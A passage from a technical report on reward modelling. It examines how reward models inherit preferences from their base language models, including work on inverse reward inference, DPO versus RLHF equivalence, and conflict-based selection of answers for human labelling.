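They also searched the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between the two families. The fine-tuning formula lets us treat any model as a fine-tuned version of any other, provided they give positive probability to the same answers. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is then β log(π_Llama/π_Gemma) plus a constant. In practice this gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

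½(π_Llama + π_Gemma) · log(π_Llama/π_Gemma).

To test this score, researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score recovered all ten. When they applied it to Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

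This shows that the reward models' disagreement was already present in the base models' probabilities, though not that either base model has an objective.

### The same comparisons on different base models

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and comparisons for both. One dataset had about 77,000 comparisons, and they drew samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another.

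With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more comparisons narrowed the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. That wasn't enough for a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow at all during training.

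Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. These models are weaker evidence about how much data is needed, because their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

Adding the same corrections to different base models can therefore produce different rewards. A flexible reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of "Love" and "Freedom" would learn people's preference between them, whatever its base. But public preference datasets mostly compare full answers to ordinary requests, so they probably contain few or no such comparisons. The reward of "Love" relative to "Freedom" then depends on the base model, like the reward of an answer that nobody compared. If two reward models fit the comparisons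 equally well, the difference between them is a lower limit on how much the data leave unidentified.

Some of the gap is estimation error, since it shrank with more data of the same kind. Four sample sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would reach zero. Asking people directly about the disputed answers would be more useful than collecting another 100,000 general comparisons.

The result also complicates our earlier test of whether people mark only what needs to change. That test checks whether the learned reward shifts after developers replace the base model, but Christian and colleagues saw the reward shift even with the same feedback. Anyone running this test should therefore build both reward models on the same language model.

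Inherited preferences can also count twice. Suppose Gemma gives "Love" four times the probability of "Freedom", and a reward model built on Gemma inherits a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of "Love". Fine-tuning Gemma on this reward with β = 1 raises the odds to 6.6 to 1, although no person expressed a preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a related bias, in which reward scores correlate with how closely an answer matches the style of particular language models. It also cites evidence that RLHF works better when the reward model and the model in training share a base, and suggests that this bias may be part of the reason.

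All the base models in these experiments date from 2024. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a newer one, Qwen3-8B-Base, and tests it separately on questions the training covered and questions it didn't. This split is well suited to finding what the training data don't determine. However, the study measures the values of language models, not reward models, so it isn't a replication. It remains uncertain how large the inherited differences are in reward models built on 2026 models.

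### Rewards read out of fine-tuned models

Another line of work looks for an objective in a model that has learned from worked examples. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that this kind of training solves the same problem as a standard method for inferring rewards, if the temperature is 1 and there is no discounting. They acknowledge that the reward is unique only up to potential shaping. To get a usable score for each token, they subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through training:

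score = log π_final(token) − log π_halfway(token).

They then trained the model further on this score, using four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 100,000 examples. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the result to the ordinary fine-tuned model 55 to 67 percent of the time across three benchmarks. Without the halfway checkpoint, this rate fell to between 40 and 51 percent. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up rewards short answers. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probabilities removes most of this bias.

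The choice of checkpoint also changes the reward, though. Suppose that the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the halfway checkpoint gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the final model gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

| Model subtracted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | −1.10 | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Halfway checkpoint | 0 | 0.69 | −0.15 |

The final model is the same in both rows, but C has the highest reward in one and B in the other. Li and colleagues chose the halfway point because it gave the best benchmark results, which is a sensible way to choose a training signal but can't establish which reward the model "really" has. In this report's terms, each row is a residual reward relative to a different base model.

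They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof uses a penalty on rewards to pick one reward function from the many that fit, and assumes that the solution reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. Under these conditions, the chosen reward is the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the expert did. If the penalty is the sum of squared rewards, that reward is zero everywhere. The theorem therefore bounds the error in estimating a reward that contains no information about the expert.

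In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar equivalence by assuming that the starting model is optimal for some unknown reward. Their experiments don't test this assumption. Their main practical result is that a smaller learning rate in the first stage of fine-tuning improves the model after preference training. Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark, for example, rose from 15.6 to 21.5 percent.

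Wang and colleagues also used the models' logits to estimate the value of partial solutions to maths problems, and found that different models ranked these values similarly. Agreement was almost perfect among four models trained on different quarters of one dataset. But all four came from the same Llama base, so they could agree for the same reason that members of a reward-model ensemble do. Wang and colleagues think that the starting model's reward may be very different from the reward in real tasks, and that fine-tuning quickly corrects it. If so, developers have little reason to add that initial reward to what they learn from people's corrections.

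### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure how ambiguous the reward is instead of returning a single estimate. They trained language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Their method compares pairs of short continuations, one from the detoxified "expert" model and one from the original, and treats the expert's as preferred. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features. A Gaussian prior on the weights, combined with the Bradley–Terry model, gives a distribution over rewards.

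They divided the pairs into five equal rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed every round, and predictions became more accurate and better calibrated. In the most practical test, they trained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward inferred after one round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round on, its text was fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

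Bou and colleagues describe this as reducing non-identifiability. But more data of the same kind fixed the problem, which makes it estimation error in the econometricians' sense. We can also work out what unlimited data would reveal. (The next two derivations are our own.) Given a continuation y1 from one model and y2 from the other, in unknown order, the log-odds that y1 is the expert's are

log[π_E(y1)/π_B(y1)] − log[π_E(y2)/π_B(y2)],

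where π_E is the expert and π_B the original model. If the expert is the exact solution to KL-penalised fine-tuning from π_B, this equals the difference in true reward divided by β. The auditor sets the same log-odds equal to s times the difference in inferred reward, where s is a scale fixed in advance. With flexible enough features, the inferred reward is therefore the true reward divided by sβ, plus a constant. Doubling s halves every reward difference without changing any prediction.

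The inferred reward is also only the residual. To recover the expert model's full reward, an auditor would have to add r0, which brings back the problem of the base temperature.

Nor does the narrowing show that the model of preferences is right. At the exact optimum of the approximation Bou and colleagues use, each weight's variance σ² changes as follows:

1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + s² Σ (difference in feature)² · E[p(1 − p)],

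where p is the predicted probability of the observed preference and the sum runs over pairs. No term in the sum is negative, so the variance can't grow. Bou and colleagues suggest that a wider distribution would be a warning of conflicting evidence, but apart from errors in the optimisation, that can't happen.

Conflicting preferences narrow the distribution faster than consistent ones, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. Suppose a single feature has a prior standard deviation of 1, s = 1, and there are 1,000 pairs that each differ by 1 on that feature. If the preferences are consistent 95 percent of the time, the standard deviation falls to about 0.14. If they are random, it falls to about 0.06. The improvement in accuracy and calibration is therefore better evidence that the reward fits than the narrower distribution is.

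Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about a text's reward and the distance of its features from the training data. This uncertainty can help flag unusual texts, but the correlation arises partly by construction, because uncertainty about a weighted sum grows with the size of the features. The method can't detect a relevant feature that the list omits.

### When the base model outweighs the comparisons

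Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and its inventors derived it from the same objective as reward-based RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two are equivalent only if, for every pair,

log[π0(preferred)/π0(rejected)] > −(reward gap)/β.

When this condition fails, the optimal RLHF model still gives the rejected answer at least as much probability as the preferred one. In the running example, the condition holds at β = 1, where the log-odds of C against A after fine-tuning are 1.21, but fails at β = 2, where they are −0.29.

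We think the methods remain equivalent here, and that the divergence Yang and colleagues describe comes from limited data. If developers record many judgements of A against C, including the 5 percent who prefer A, the DPO loss is lowest at log-odds of 1.21 for β = 1 and −0.29 for β = 2, exactly as for RLHF. If they record only one judgement, DPO pushes the odds of the winner towards infinity, whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra linking the methods always holds, and they base their claim on this second case.

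Their condition is still useful because it shows how often the base model outweighs the comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5 percent of pairs in a standard dataset. The base log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average reward gap divided by β was 0.20.

That average implies a reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, people would then choose the better answer 50.5 percent of the time, so the scores are probably in some other unit. If the gap were 100 times larger, people would choose the better answer 88 percent of the time, but the condition would still fail for about 30 percent of pairs, assuming the base log-odds are normally distributed.

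We can also use the spread of 46.7 to quantify our earlier doubts about adding r0 for long answers. When the log-probabilities of two answers differ by that much, a residual of 3 in favour of the less likely one changes the ranking only if α is below about 0.06.

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin to DPO so that the model ends up preferring the answers people chose. To test it, they deliberately spoiled the starting model by training it on rejected answers from part of the dataset, then used the rest for DPO or CPO. The last two columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answers to user requests:

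| Data used to spoil the model | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better than DPO here. Its lead was only 1.5 points when training started from the unspoiled model, in a separate test with a different judge. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of a worse starting model, because using more data to spoil the model left less for the preference training.

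Whether developers should want CPO's guarantee depends on what people's comparisons mean. If people judged the answers' full merits, a model that ranks the rejected answer higher gets their preferences wrong. If they recorded only the change they wanted, the base model's ranking may be right, and forcing the chosen answer to rank higher discards r0. The experiments don't distinguish these cases.

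### Asking where the base model and the reward disagree

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, use conflict between the base model and the reward model to decide which answers people should check. For each prompt, they sample several answers and standardise both the rewards and the base log-probabilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer's conflict score is the absolute difference between its two standardised values. In the running example, the scores for A, B and C are 1.83, 0.89 and 2.72, so C has the most conflict.

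Standardising removes the base temperature, so developers don't need to know it, but it also removes the size of the disagreement. Rewards of (0, 0, 0.03) would give the same conflict scores as (0, 0, 3), although a mistake would matter much less with the smaller rewards.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model and a smaller reward model on mostly different parts of a dataset, so that each had gaps in its knowledge. They then collected new labels, retrained the reward model and used it to fine-tune the language model. The table shows the results with GPT-4o's labels and the strictest conflict threshold, as scored by separate reward models:

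| New labels | Safety score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random answers | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| The same number of high-conflict answers | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Choosing answers by conflict worked better than choosing them at random on both tasks. However, the safety results may be noisy, because the random method also improved sharply as the threshold rose, even though a stricter threshold means fewer labels. The choice of answers doesn't easily explain that improvement. GPT-4o and other reward models replaced people throughout, so the experiments don't show how well human reviewers would judge these cases. *Learning from Failures* (2025) takes a related approach to inferring rewards, concentrating on pairs that the model is uncertain about or gets wrong.

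We can't tell from better scores whether the new labels narrowed an identified set or just reduced estimation error. New labels can in principle narrow the set. In the running example, a high conflict score is a reason to ask whether A or C is better overall, and the answer would limit the possible values of α.

Liu and colleagues assume that when a strong base model and the reward model agree, they are probably right. This assumption is less safe if the reward model inherited its preferences from the same base model. For example, a Gemma language model and a Gemma reward model might both favour "Love" over "Freedom". The conflict score would then be low, and nobody would ask what people prefer. Using a reward model from a different family would expose more of these cases, but not the biases that both families share.
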